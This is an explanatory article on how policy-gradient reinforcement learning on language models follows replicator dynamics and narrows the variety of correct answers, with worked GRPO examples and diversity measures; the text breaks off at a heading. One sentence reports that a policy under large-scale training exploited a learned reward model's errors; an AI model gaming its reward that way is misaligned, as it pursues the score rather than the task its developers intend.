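# Softmax policy gradient as replicator dynamics, and why reinforcement learning narrows what language models say

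## Reinforcement learning on language models, and how output diversity is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the results, and making high-scoring actions more probable. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Answers that score above average become more probable, much as organisms with above-average fitness become a larger share of a population under natural selection. In one idealized form of this training, the probabilities follow the rule biologists call the replicator equation.

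Selection can also reduce variety. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, note that reinforcement learning often makes a model's single answers more accurate while lowering the chance that a large batch of its answers contains a correct one. It is hard to tell how much of this narrowing is necessary for accuracy without careful measurement, because the common measures of variety can give conflicting results for the same model.

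### From logits to probabilities

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each position it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Here z(i) is the logit of option i, and the sum runs over all options. Only differences between logits matter, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raising one logit by 0.69 doubles that option's probability relative to each of the others. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole output. The model's policy, written p, is the resulting distribution over outputs for a given prompt.

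Toy versions give each complete answer its own logit instead of modeling individual tokens. Suppose a model gives five kinds of answer to the prompt "solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0". Three reach the correct roots, 2 and 3, by factoring, by the quadratic formula or by completing the square. The fourth has the signs reversed, and the fifth contains an arithmetic slip. Each kind is a mode, a class of outputs that count as the same answer or the same approach. If the logits are 1.79, 1.10, 0, 2.30 and 1.61, their exponentials are about 6, 3, 1, 10 and 5, which add up to 25. The probabilities are therefore 24%, 12% and 4% for the correct approaches, 40% for the sign error and 20% for the slip. The model's accuracy on this prompt is the total for the three correct approaches, 40%.

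### Where rewards come from

A reward is a number that scores an output. For open-ended requests, it usually comes from a second model, the reward model, which developers fit to people's choices between pairs of answers. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one answer beats another is the softmax of their two scores. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a single score per answer cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

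Mathematics and programming allow automatic checks instead. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, compared a final answer in a specified format with the known solution, and ran code against test cases. They avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because, in large-scale training, the policy tended to exploit the reward model's errors. They used reward models for general requests, but the preferences behind the helpfulness scores came from another language model, which judged each pair of answers four times with their order shuffled. The team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner.

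### One training step on eight samples

Guo and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that scores each output against others for the same prompt. They drew 16 outputs per question, while Yu, Li and Wu (2026) drew eight in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*. Suppose eight outputs for the quadratic include two correct answers by factoring, one by the formula, none by completing the square, three sign errors and two slips. Correct answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the group's mean reward is 0.375.

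An output's advantage is its reward minus the average reward under the current policy. GRPO estimates that average from the group, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) computes the standard deviation by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the group size, which gives 0.484 here. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. Dividing by seven instead of eight gives +1.21 and −0.72. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate, along with group size and the variety of the rewards.

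The update pushes the log-probability of each sampled output up or down in proportion to its advantage. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, a step size of one changes each mode's logit in the toy policy by the sum of its samples' advantages, divided by eight. The logit rises by 0.32 for factoring and 0.16 for the formula, falls by 0.29 for the sign error and 0.19 for the slip, and stays the same for completing the square. Applying the softmax function again gives probabilities of 34%, 14% and 4% for the correct approaches and 31% and 17% for the errors, so accuracy rises from 40% to 52%. Completing the square is as correct as factoring, but its probability barely changes because no sample happened to use it.

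Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it enlarges the advantages on questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A single correct answer in a group of eight has an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 for each correct answer when half the group is correct. If all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

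GRPO has two further parts that restrain the update. Clipping limits the incentive to move an output's probability far from its value at the time of sampling, which matters when several updates reuse the same samples. The KL penalty is a cost for moving away from the reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(p, p_ref) = Σ p(i) ln( p(i) / p_ref(i) )

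The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The step above moves the toy policy by a divergence of 0.035. A weight, beta, sets how heavily training penalizes the divergence. Guo and colleagues used a beta of 0.001 in their reasoning runs and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the pull toward the original model was weak.

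### Entropy, effective modes and pass@k

Entropy measures how uncertain the next draw from a distribution is:

H = −Σ p(i) ln p(i)

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln n, when n options are equally likely. The starting policy for the quadratic has an entropy of 1.41, which is hard to interpret by itself. Ecologists had the same difficulty when they used entropy to compare communities of species. Their solution, described by Jost and González-Oreja in *Midiendo la diversidad biológica*, is to take the exponential of the entropy. This gives an effective number, which is the number of equally common species that would have the same entropy. For the five answers, the effective number is 4.1.

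Wrong answers make up much of that variety. Among correct answers, the three approaches have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.90 and an effective number of 2.45. For a user who wants a choice of sound methods, this is equivalent to having about two and a half equally common ones.

Pass@k, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made a standard measure for generated programs, is the chance that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. When the accuracy a is known, the formula is simple, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows:

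pass@k = 1 − (1 − a)^k

For the starting policy, pass@1 is 0.40, pass@4 is 0.87 and pass@8 is 0.98. Researchers must estimate pass@k from a finite number of outputs, and inserting the observed accuracy into this formula gives a biased estimate. Chen and colleagues generate n outputs, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k of the n outputs, chosen at random, include a correct one. With three correct out of eight, this gives 0.643 for pass@2, where the simple formula gives 0.609 and the true value is 0.64. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the estimate assumes independent samples from the same prompt.

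Many researchers treat pass@k at large k as a sign of diversity, and some evidence supports this. Chen and colleagues found that their program-writing model, Codex, solved 28.8% of problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. They also varied the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax, so higher values flatten the distribution. For one of their smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

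But on a single prompt, pass@k depends only on accuracy, not on how many different correct solutions the model produces, a limitation that *LUMOS* (2026) also notes. Averaged over many prompts, pass@k can fall when the model becomes consistently wrong on some of them, even if average accuracy rises. Suppose a model has 40% accuracy on each of two problems, which gives an average pass@8 of 0.98. If training makes it always right on the first and always wrong on the second, average accuracy rises to 50% while average pass@8 drops to 0.50. The drop reflects a real loss, because the model no longer solves the second problem even occasionally, but pass@8 doesn't show whether it has one method or five for the first.

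### Learning, mode collapse and rewording

Mode collapse is the concentration of probability on few modes, beyond what the gain in quality requires. The definition includes this condition because any training that works must take probability away from something. Four versions of the toy policy illustrate the difference. In the rows with collapse, factoring holds 98% of the correct probability and each of the other approaches holds 1%. In every row, sign errors are twice as common as slips.

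| Policy | Accuracy | Pass@8 | Entropy | Effective number of correct modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.98 | 1.41 | 2.45 |
| Learning only | 0.80 | above 0.99 | 1.35 | 2.45 |
| Collapse only | 0.40 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| Learning and collapse | 0.80 | above 0.99 | 0.72 | 1.12 |

Learning moves probability from wrong answers to right ones. In the "learning only" row, this doubles accuracy without changing the mixture of correct approaches. Overall entropy still falls a little because the model is less likely to err. Pass@8 is the same with and without collapse, and only the last column isolates the loss of methods.

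That column follows Yu and colleagues' definition. They keep only the outputs with a correct final answer and valid reasoning, group them by core solution strategy, and take the exponential of the entropy over the groups. Correct-solution mode collapse occurs when training concentrates probability on a substantially smaller effective set of these strategies, suppressing some that the initial policy used with non-negligible probability. The suppressed strategies need not reach zero probability, and under a softmax policy with finite logits they never do. Yu and colleagues call a decline "contraction" unless it crosses a threshold fixed in advance, and they reserve "harmful collapse" for cases where pass@k at large k, or performance on unfamiliar problems, also falls. The definition's weak point is that someone has to decide whether two derivations use the same strategy, and dividing strategies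 more finely creates more modes that can be lost.

Training software usually logs token-level entropy instead, which is the average uncertainty about the next token. This measure doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, or strategy from wording. Suppose that a solution is 100 tokens long, that its first token determines the approach and has an entropy of 0.90, and that each remaining token has an entropy of 0.30 from uncertainty about phrasing. The average is 0.306. If the model abandons every approach but one, the average falls to 0.297, a change that would be easy to miss on a training chart. If it keeps all three approaches but settles on standard phrasing, with an entropy of 0.10 for each remaining token, the average falls to 0.108. So a fall in token-level entropy may accompany learning or mode collapse, or may only reflect a change in wording.

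### The most entropy a given accuracy allows

Another approach is to ask how much variety a policy could have kept. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, answer this with an "iso-accuracy entropy ceiling". They studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, on variants of tic-tac-toe, where a solver can list every optimal move. The measure itself does not depend on the training method. If k of n options are correct and the policy gives them a total probability a, entropy is highest when the policy spreads a evenly over the correct options and the rest evenly over the wrong ones:

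H_max(a) = h(a) + a ln k + (1 − a) ln(n − k)

Here h(a) is the entropy of whether the outcome is right or wrong. (Sha and colleagues use logarithms to base 2, which only changes the unit.) For the quadratic, with three correct modes out of five, the ceiling is 1.53 at 40% accuracy and 1.52 at 80%, so doubling the accuracy requires almost no loss of entropy. The policy that both learned and collapsed has an entropy of 0.72, which is 0.80 below the ceiling, and greater accuracy cannot explain that gap.

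The gap also reflects factors other than mode collapse. It counts unevenness among wrong answers, and it gives more weight to unevenness among correct ones as accuracy rises. In the "learning only" row it grows from 0.11 to 0.17 although the mixture of correct approaches is unchanged. Small samples also widen the gap. Sha and colleagues drew eight moves per board position, and entropy computed from so few draws is too low on average unless corrected, so even a policy on the ceiling would appear to lie below it. For free text, nobody can list all the correct answers, so the effective number of correct modes is the more practical measure.

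### The evolutionary vocabulary

In population genetics, a type is a variant within a population, and its share is the fraction of the population that belongs to it. For a language model, the types are modes and the shares are their probabilities. Fitness is the growth rate of a type, which corresponds to the reward of a mode, including any bonus or penalty. Selection is the change in shares caused by differences in fitness. Drift is random change in shares caused by finite sampling, as when completing the square happened not to appear in a group of eight. Mutation is a flow of probability to types regardless of their fitness, and it can restore a type that has vanished. The comparison is based only on how the shares change from one step to the next, since a policy has no organisms or offspring.

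## The replicator equation and the two forms of policy gradient

The replicator equation describes how the shares of competing types change when some types grow faster than others. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced it in 1978 in evolutionary game theory, where a strategy's growth depends on which other strategies are present. The equation also describes one form of policy gradient, a method that adjusts a policy's logits to raise average reward. The form closest to common practice follows a similar equation with an extra factor.

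### Growth relative to the average

Suppose type i has n(i) members, and its numbers grow at the rate r(i), so that dn(i)/dt = r(i) n(i). The whole population then grows at the average of these rates, weighted by share: r_mean = Σ p(j) r(j). The share p(i) is n(i) divided by the population's size, so it grows at the difference between the two rates:

dp(i)/dt = p(i) [r(i) − r_mean]

This is the replicator equation. For a language model, r(i) is the reward of output i, and the bracketed term is its advantage. An output with a probability of 10% and an advantage of 0.75 initially gains 7.5 percentage points of probability per unit of time.

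The logarithm of p(i)/p(j) changes at the rate r(i) − r(j), so the average reward does not affect the ratio between two types. If the rewards are constant, each share at time t is proportional to its starting value times exp(r(i) t). A type with a share of zero stays at zero, which is why *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009) calls the equation "non-innovative". With constant rewards, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards. This is a form of the geneticist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) treats the theorem as a mathematical fact that happens to model evolution, so it can also hold for a policy.

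### The plain policy gradient

The plain policy gradient treats average reward, Σ p(j) r(j), as a function of the logits and moves each logit in proportion to its effect on that average. To find the effect, start with the softmax function. Raising z(i) slightly raises p(i) at the rate p(i) [1 − p(i)] and lowers every other p(j) at the rate p(i) p(j). Multiplying each of these changes by the corresponding reward and adding them up gives p(i) r(i) − p(i) r_mean. So gradient ascent moves the logits according to:

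dz(i)/dt = p(i) [r(i) − r_mean]

The next step is to convert this movement of the logits into a movement of the probabilities, which requires the softmax derivative again. Whatever the logits do, a probability changes at a rate equal to itself times the difference between its own logit's speed and the average logit speed:

dp(i)/dt = p(i) [dz(i)/dt − Σ p(j) dz(j)/dt]

Substituting the plain gradient for the logit speeds gives:

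dp(i)/dt = p(i) { p(i) [r(i) − r_mean] − Σ p(j)² [r(j) − r_mean] }

The extra p(i) inside the braces comes from using the softmax derivative twice, once to find the gradient and once to turn logit changes into probability changes. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) expresses this in matrix form. The update applies the softmax Jacobian (the table of all these derivatives) twice, while the replicator equation applies it once. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) derives the same logit equation for a model that mixes several fixed behaviors, with mixture weights in place of output probabilities, and notes that it is similar but not identical to the replicator equation.

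The braces contain a quantity for output i minus the average of that quantity, so the plain rule is also a replicator equation, but with a different fitness. That fitness is p(i) [r(i) − r_mean], the output's advantage multiplied by its probability. Selection is therefore frequency-dependent, meaning that an output's fitness depends on how common it is, even though the rewards are fixed. Among equally good answers, the plain rule favors the more common one, whereas the original equation leaves their ratio unchanged.

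Sampling explains the extra factor more intuitively. Training uses sampled outputs to adjust the logits. An output with 12% probability supplies about 12% of the samples, so its logit receives about 12% of the adjustments. In the eight-sample step on the quadratic, the logit for factoring rose twice as far as the logit for the formula because two samples used factoring and one used the formula.

With exact averages, GRPO moves the policy for each prompt along the same path as the plain rule, but at a different pace. This is because dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards multiplies every logit speed for that prompt by the same number. If a policy has one correct output and one wrong one, and its accuracy is a, accuracy rises in proportion to a(1 − a) under the replicator equation and to the square of that product under the plain rule. Rad and colleagues find a power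 of 3/2 for GRPO with error-free rewards. At 1% accuracy, the rate of improvement is 4% of the rate at 50% accuracy under the replicator equation, 0.8% under GRPO and 0.16% under the plain rule.

### The natural policy gradient and the Shahshahani metric

Gradient ascent moves in the direction of greatest improvement per unit of distance, so its direction depends on the measure of distance. The plain policy gradient uses the Euclidean distance between logit vectors. Under this measure, raising a logit by 0.1 is the same distance whether the output has a probability of 50% or 0.1%, although it moves far more probability in the first case.

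The natural policy gradient measures how far the distribution itself has moved, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For small changes d(i) in the probabilities, which must add up to zero, the divergence is approximately:

KL(p + d, p) ≈ ½ Σ d(i)² / p(i)

The sum on the right, without the ½, is the squared length of the change under the Shahshahani metric, named after the mathematician who published it in a 1979 monograph on population genetics. Statisticians call it the Fisher information metric. A change of one percentage point adds more to the sum when the output is rare. Raising an output from 1% to 2% contributes 0.01, fifty times the 0.0002 contributed by raising one from 50% to 51%.

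The replicator equation follows from this definition of distance. A change d raises average reward by Σ r(i) d(i). From this we subtract a distance penalty of (1/2s) Σ d(i)² / p(i), where s sets the step size. The difference is largest when d(i) = s p(i) [r(i) − c], where the constant c makes the changes sum to zero. Only c = r_mean does this, so the direction of steepest ascent is p(i) [r(i) − r_mean].

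Working in logits gives the same result. The natural gradient multiplies the plain gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which converts logit changes into distances between distributions. For a softmax policy with one logit per output, that matrix is the softmax Jacobian, and the plain gradient is the Jacobian applied to the list of rewards. The inverse therefore cancels it and leaves the rewards. (The matrix has no ordinary inverse, since adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, but for the same reason one can subtract r_mean from all of them.) The logits then move at:

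dz(i)/dt = r(i) − r_mean

The average of these speeds is zero, so converting them into probability changes gives exactly dp(i)/dt = p(i) [r(i) − r_mean]. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) sets the two logit equations side by side. Both can be written as p(i)^q [r(i) − r_mean], where q is 0 for the natural gradient and 1 for the plain one.

The geometric result has a longer history in biology. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* credits Shahshahani with a special case and gives a general version, which requires the fitnesses to be the partial derivatives of a single function. Average reward is such a function when each output has a fixed reward. In a game, where one player's payoffs depend on the others' choices, such a function may not exist. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) shows that each player who follows the replicator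 equation still moves in the direction that increases their own payoff fastest under this metric.

Both forms raise average reward as long as any two outputs with positive probability differ in reward, and neither can raise an output's probability from exactly zero. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the plain rule, like the natural one, drives the probability of every output with less than the maximum reward toward zero. The two forms differ in the path the probabilities follow, how long they take, and how they divide probability among outputs that tie for the maximum.

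### One step with three outputs

Suppose a policy has three outputs, A, B and C, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the average reward is 0.25. The table shows a single step of size 1 under each rule.

| Output | Start | Advantage | Logit change, plain | Result, plain | Logit change, natural | Result, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | −0.25 | −0.150 | 54.5% | −0.25 | 43.9% |
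| B | 30% | +0.25 | +0.075 | 34.1% | +0.25 | 36.2% |
| C | 10% | +0.75 | +0.075 | 11.4% | +0.75 | 19.9% |

C has three times the advantage of B, but B is three times as common, so the plain rule raises their logits by the same amount. The ratio of B to C stays at 3 to 1 even though C earns twice the reward. The natural rule lowers the ratio to 1.8 to 1.

Some of the difference is speed, because the plain rule multiplies every advantage by a number below 1. Average reward rises to 0.28 under the plain rule and 0.38 under the natural one. A larger step would narrow that gap, but it can't make the results equal. A plain step of 2.9 brings A down to 43.9%, the same as under the natural rule, but leaves B at 42% and C at 14%. Making a bad answer less likely and making the best one more likely are partly separate tasks, and the plain rule is slower at the second when the best answer is rare.

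### Multiplicative weights and two uses of the KL divergence

Computer scientists arrived at the natural rule by another route. The multiplicative weights algorithm, also called Hedge, multiplies the probability of each option by the exponential of its reward and then rescales:

p_new(i) = p(i) exp(s r(i)) / Σ p(j) exp(s r(j))

Here s is again the step size. Since the probabilities come from exponentials of logits, this update is the same as adding s r(i) to each logit, which is one step of the natural policy gradient. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) states the equivalence for tasks with a sequence of decisions, where the expected total of future rewards replaces r(i).

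For a small step, exp(s r(i)) is approximately 1 + s r(i), and the denominator is approximately 1 + s r_mean. The change in probability is therefore s p(i) [r(i) − r_mean] plus terms of order s². Dividing by s and letting s go to zero gives the replicator equation. In the three-output example, this approximation is off by as much as 2.4 percentage points at a step size of 1, and by less than 0.03 at a step size of 0.1. When rewards are fixed, repeated steps of any size give the exact solution of the replicator equation, which multiplies each starting probability by exp(r(i) t) and renormalizes, where t is the sum of the step sizes. Small steps become necessary when rewards change with the policy.

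*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the replicator equation as the limit of standard learning rules as the step size goes to zero. This is true of multiplicative weights but not of the plain policy gradient, which keeps its extra factor however small the steps are.

Multiplicative weights also solves an optimization problem that contains a KL divergence. As Rad and colleagues show, p_new is the distribution q that maximizes

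Σ q(i) r(i) − (1/s) KL(q, p)

where p is the policy just before the step. They label the resulting dynamics "GRPO with KL regularization", which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty in GRPO as developers normally use it. That penalty measures distance from a reference model that stays fixed, or nearly so, throughout training.

In the three-output example, maximizing the expression above with s = 1 gives 44% for A, 36% for B and 20% for C, as in the table. If p is the previous policy, the next maximization starts from these new values. After two steps C has 34%, after ten it has 98%, and it continues toward 100%. The divergence limits the size of each step but not where training ends. If p is instead a fixed reference model and the penalty has a weight beta of 1, the same maximization gives the policy at the end of training, and C never gets past 20%.

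A fixed reference does this by altering fitness. In *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) and *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), the natural gradient of a penalized objective is a replicator-like equation in which the fitness of an output includes the term −beta ln(p(i)/p_ref(i)). This term lowers the fitness of an output that has become more common than it was in the reference model and raises the fitness of one that has become rarer. Guo and colleagues replace the reference model every 400 steps, which is somewhere between the two uses.

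Adding a penalty for divergence from the previous policy doesn't by itself turn the plain policy gradient into the natural one. At the start of a step, the current and previous policies are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. A single gradient step in the logits therefore follows the plain policy gradient, with or without the penalty. The replicator equation appears only if the algorithm solves the maximization, exactly or nearly, before it replaces the previous policy with the new one.

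### From Cross's rule to Neural Replicator Dynamics

The link between reinforcement learning and the replicator equation predates its use for language models. In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) studied the economist John Cross's version of a learning model that psychologists had proposed in the 1950s. A player chooses an action i at random according to their current probabilities and receives a payoff r between 0 and 1. The action's probability p(i) then rises by a small fraction of r [1 − p(i)], and the probability p(j) of each other action j falls by the same fraction of r p(j).

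Under Cross's rule, each probability changes on average in proportion to p(i) [r(i) − r_mean]. Börgers and Sarin showed that this learning process converges to the replicator dynamics in a continuous-time limit, which gave evolutionary game theory an interpretation that didn't depend on biology. The factor of p(i) arises because a player tries common actions more often. Cross's rule has no logits, so there is no softmax function to add a second factor.

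Later work derived the equation from learning rules that do keep scores. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* considers agents that total the rewards from each action and use the totals to choose among actions. When the agents forget nothing and are equally sensitive to rewards, their behavior follows replicator equations. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) treats score-based learning and Cross's rule as distinct processes with the same limit. According to *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026), Karl Tuyls and colleagues extended the framework to Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action and favors those with high estimates.

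*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) brought policy gradients into this line of work. Its algorithm, NeuRD, trains a neural network to move each logit by the action's advantage, without multiplying by the action's probability. Implementing it takes a one-line code change that skips the gradient through the softmax. With one logit per action, NeuRD is identical to Hedge. In a larger network, it applies the natural gradient only at the softmax and the ordinary gradient everywhere else, so it avoids inverting a very large Fisher matrix.

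The same paper includes a theorem that describes the plain policy gradient as an approximation to the replicator equation, which seems to contradict the distinction between the two forms. The proof uses the replicator equation's next policy as a target and takes one gradient step toward it. The target differs from the current policy by s p(i) [r(i) − r_mean], and the gradient step adds exactly this amount to the logits. But reaching the target would require a logit change of about s [r(i) − r_mean]. The plain rule therefore moves the policy toward the target but falls short of it, most severely for rare outputs.

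Hennes and colleagues demonstrated this drawback with matching pennies. The learner and an opponent each choose heads or tails, and the learner wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, so the learner's best fixed strategy is to always play tails. The learner sees the reward of both actions in every round, which removes sampling noise. They measured regret, the amount by which the learner's total reward falls short of the best fixed strategy's.

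Hedge's regret stayed nearly constant as the number of rounds increased. The plain policy gradient's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even with its step size tuned separately for each game length. When the learner was given a third action that always forfeits the round, the plain policy gradient's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while Hedge's still didn't grow.

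Suppose the learner has reached 98% heads, 1% tails and 1% forfeit when the opponent switches. Heads now loses, so the average reward is −0.98, and tails has an advantage of +1.98. The logit for tails rises at 1.98 under the natural rule but at 0.0198 under the plain rule, because tails has a probability of only 1%. The logit for heads falls about as slowly under the plain rule, because heads accounts for nearly all of the average reward and therefore has an advantage of just −0.02. As a result, tails gains on heads about fifty times faster under the natural rule. Under the plain rule, forfeiting also picks up some of the probability that should go to tails, because its logit hardly moves as heads declines.

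Hennes and colleagues also changed the rewards during training in poker variants and other small games. With neural networks, they reversed the sign of the rewards every 330,000 iterations. NeuRD got closer to equilibrium play than the plain rule in all three games, and did so faster. These experiments are good evidence that the extra factor slows recovery when an action that was once bad becomes good. Their design favors NeuRD, however, because it includes reversals that most training on fixed rewards does not.

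Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, identified a drawback of NeuRD. When an algorithm has only the rewards of the actions it samples, it must divide each reward by the action's probability to correct for how often it samples that action. In the plain update, this division cancels the extra factor of the action's probability. NeuRD lacks that factor, so the reward for an action with a probability of 1% is multiplied by 100 whenever the action is sampled, which makes the updates much noisier.

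They compared the two rules on two standard control tasks with fixed rules, running each setting 20 times. In one, where a basket must catch falling balls, NeuRD was less reliable with the full correction and nearly matched the plain rule once they removed it. In the other, balancing a pole on a cart, NeuRD did substantially worse. The comparison somewhat favored the plain rule, because they tuned the learning rate for it and used the same value for NeuRD. Still, the noise is a practical reason to accept the extra factor, and a language model has far more possible outputs than these tasks have actions.

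### What the derivations assume

Both derivations rest on four assumptions: a single prompt, an independent logit for each output, exact expectations and small steps.

The single-prompt assumption is the mildest. If every prompt had its own logits, the response distribution for each prompt would follow the equation independently, at a rate that depends on how often the prompt appears in training.

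Exact expectations mean the update uses the true average over all outputs, as if the group were infinitely large. With a group of eight or sixteen samples, the policy fluctuates around the predicted path, and a rare output often receives no direct push.

If the steps are small, a differential equation can approximate a sequence of updates, and GRPO's clipping can be ignored. Rad and colleagues find that clipping and the reweighting of reused samples affect only terms of order s² and above when steps are small compared with the clipping limits.

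Independent logits are the hardest assumption to defend. A language model computes all its outputs from shared parameters, so raising the probability of one usually changes others. Another difficulty would remain even without shared parameters, because a mode is a group of outputs rather than a single one. Suppose that all the outputs in a mode earn the same reward. Under the replicator equation, their changes add up to a replicator equation for the mode, however finely its probability is divided among them. The plain rule gives no such equation, because the push on a mode depends on the sum of the squared probabilities of its outputs. For a mode with a probability of 30%, this sum is 0.09 if the mode is a single output, but 0.0009 if it consists of a hundred equally likely wordings.

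Rad and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each mode one effective logit, and they regard their results as independent, within reason, of how one groups outputs into modes. This independence is exact for the replicator equation. Claiming it for the plain rule amounts to assuming that all the wordings of an approach become more or less likely together, which shared parameters may make roughly true.

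## Why the commoner of two equally good answers can win

If every correct answer earns a reward of 1, the reward doesn't favor any correct answer over another. The natural policy gradient therefore preserves their relative proportions, but the plain policy gradient gradually favors the more common one. This happens even when each update uses exact averages over all possible outputs, so it doesn't depend on which answers the model happens to sample.

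### The ratio between two answers

Suppose answers A and B both earn the reward r. Softmax divides the exponentials of their logits by the same total, so the logarithm of p(A)/p(B) equals the difference between the logits, z(A) − z(B). The log-ratio's rate of change is therefore the rate of change of z(A) minus that of z(B).

Under the natural policy gradient, that difference is zero, because A and B have the same advantage. Under the plain policy gradient, a remainder is left:

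d/dt ln[p(A)/p(B)] = p(A) [r − r_mean] − p(B) [r − r_mean] = [p(A) − p(B)] [r − r_mean]

Suppose r is the highest reward available and some other output earns less. Then r is above the average, and if A starts out more common than B, the right-hand side is positive and the ratio rises. Barzdukas and colleagues call this "amplification" and prove that the ratio never stops rising. They believe the result is new. In a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the research group Geodesic gave a more elementary proof. A could lose its lead only after the ratio fell back to its starting value, which can't happen because the ratio rises for as long as A leads.

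There is also a conserved quantity, which shows how far the process can go. Write p(A) as exp(z(A))/Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Dividing the plain rule for z(A) by exp(z(A)) gives:

exp(−z(A)) dz(A)/dt = [r − r_mean] / Z

The left-hand side is the speed at which exp(−z(A)) falls. The right-hand side contains nothing specific to A, so exp(−z(B)) falls at the same speed. The difference between them never changes:

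exp(−z(B)) − exp(−z(A)) = constant

If A is more common than B, the constant is positive. As training raises both logits, exp(−z(A)) can shrink toward zero, so z(A) can rise without limit. But exp(−z(B)) can never fall below the constant, so z(B) has a ceiling. If the two answers start equally likely, the constant is zero and they stay that way, though any small difference between them would grow.

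The same law has the opposite effect on two equally bad answers. Training lowers their logits, so both inverse exponentials grow while the difference between them stays fixed, and their ratio approaches 1.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy gives answer A with probability 30%, answer B with 20% and a wrong answer C with 50%. The reward is 1 for A and B and 0 for C. Only differences between logits matter, so each logit can start at the logarithm of its answer's probability. Then exp(−z(A)) starts at 3.33 and exp(−z(B)) at 5, and the conserved difference is 5/3. Since exp(−z(A)) is always positive, exp(−z(B)) stays above 5/3, so exp(z(B)) can never exceed 0.6, three times its starting value.

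One more fact makes it possible to calculate the whole path. The plain rule's logit changes always add up to zero, so the product of the three exponentials stays at 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.03. If u stands for the current value of exp(−z(A)), the odds of a wrong answer are:

p(C) / [1 − p(C)] = 0.03 u² (u + 5/3)² / (2u + 5/3)

Solving this for u at a given error rate gives the ratio of A to B, (u + 5/3)/u. The table compares the two rules at equal error rates. Time is the sum of the step sizes.

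| Wrong answers left | A and B, natural | Time, natural | A and B, plain | Time, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30%, 20% | 0 | 30%, 20% | 0 |
| 10% | 54%, 36% | 2.2 | 62%, 28% | 9 |
| 1% | 59%, 40% | 4.6 | 82%, 17% | 66 |
| 0.1% | 60%, 40% | 6.9 | 93%, 7% | 560 |
| 0.01% | 60%, 40% | 9.2 | 97%, 3% | 5,200 |

Under the plain rule, collapse is always partial but increases as training continues. The effective number of correct answers starts at 1.96 and falls to 1.6 when the wrong answer's probability is 1%, then to 1.3 when it is 0.1%. Between those last two points, accuracy rises by less than one percentage point while B's probability falls by ten points. Late in training, B's probability is roughly proportional to the square root of the error rate, so a hundredfold reduction in errors makes B about ten times rarer.

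Under the plain rule, each tenfold reduction in errors eventually takes about ten times as long as the one before, which limits the damage in practice. GRPO follows the same path faster. Rad and colleagues find that, with error-free rewards, its probability of a wrong answer eventually falls with the inverse square of time, so each tenfold reduction takes only about three times as long as the one before.

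The starting accuracy also matters. Suppose A and B again split the correct probability 60/40, but the policy starts out right only 5% of the time, so A has 3% and B has 2%. By the time the error rate falls to 1%, A has 94% and B has 5%. The logits must move much further to reach the same accuracy, so A's advantage grows more. In this model, training narrows the choice of methods most on the problems that were hardest at the start.

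The result also depends on what counts as one answer. Suppose A is two wordings, each with its own logit and a probability of 15%. B, at 20%, is now the most common single output. When errors reach 1%, B has 56% and the two wordings of A have 43% between them, so the method that started out rarer is now more common. The natural policy gradient would still give A 59% and B 40%. The original result holds only if the probabilities of the two wordings rise and fall together.

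### Correct answers concentrate while errors even out

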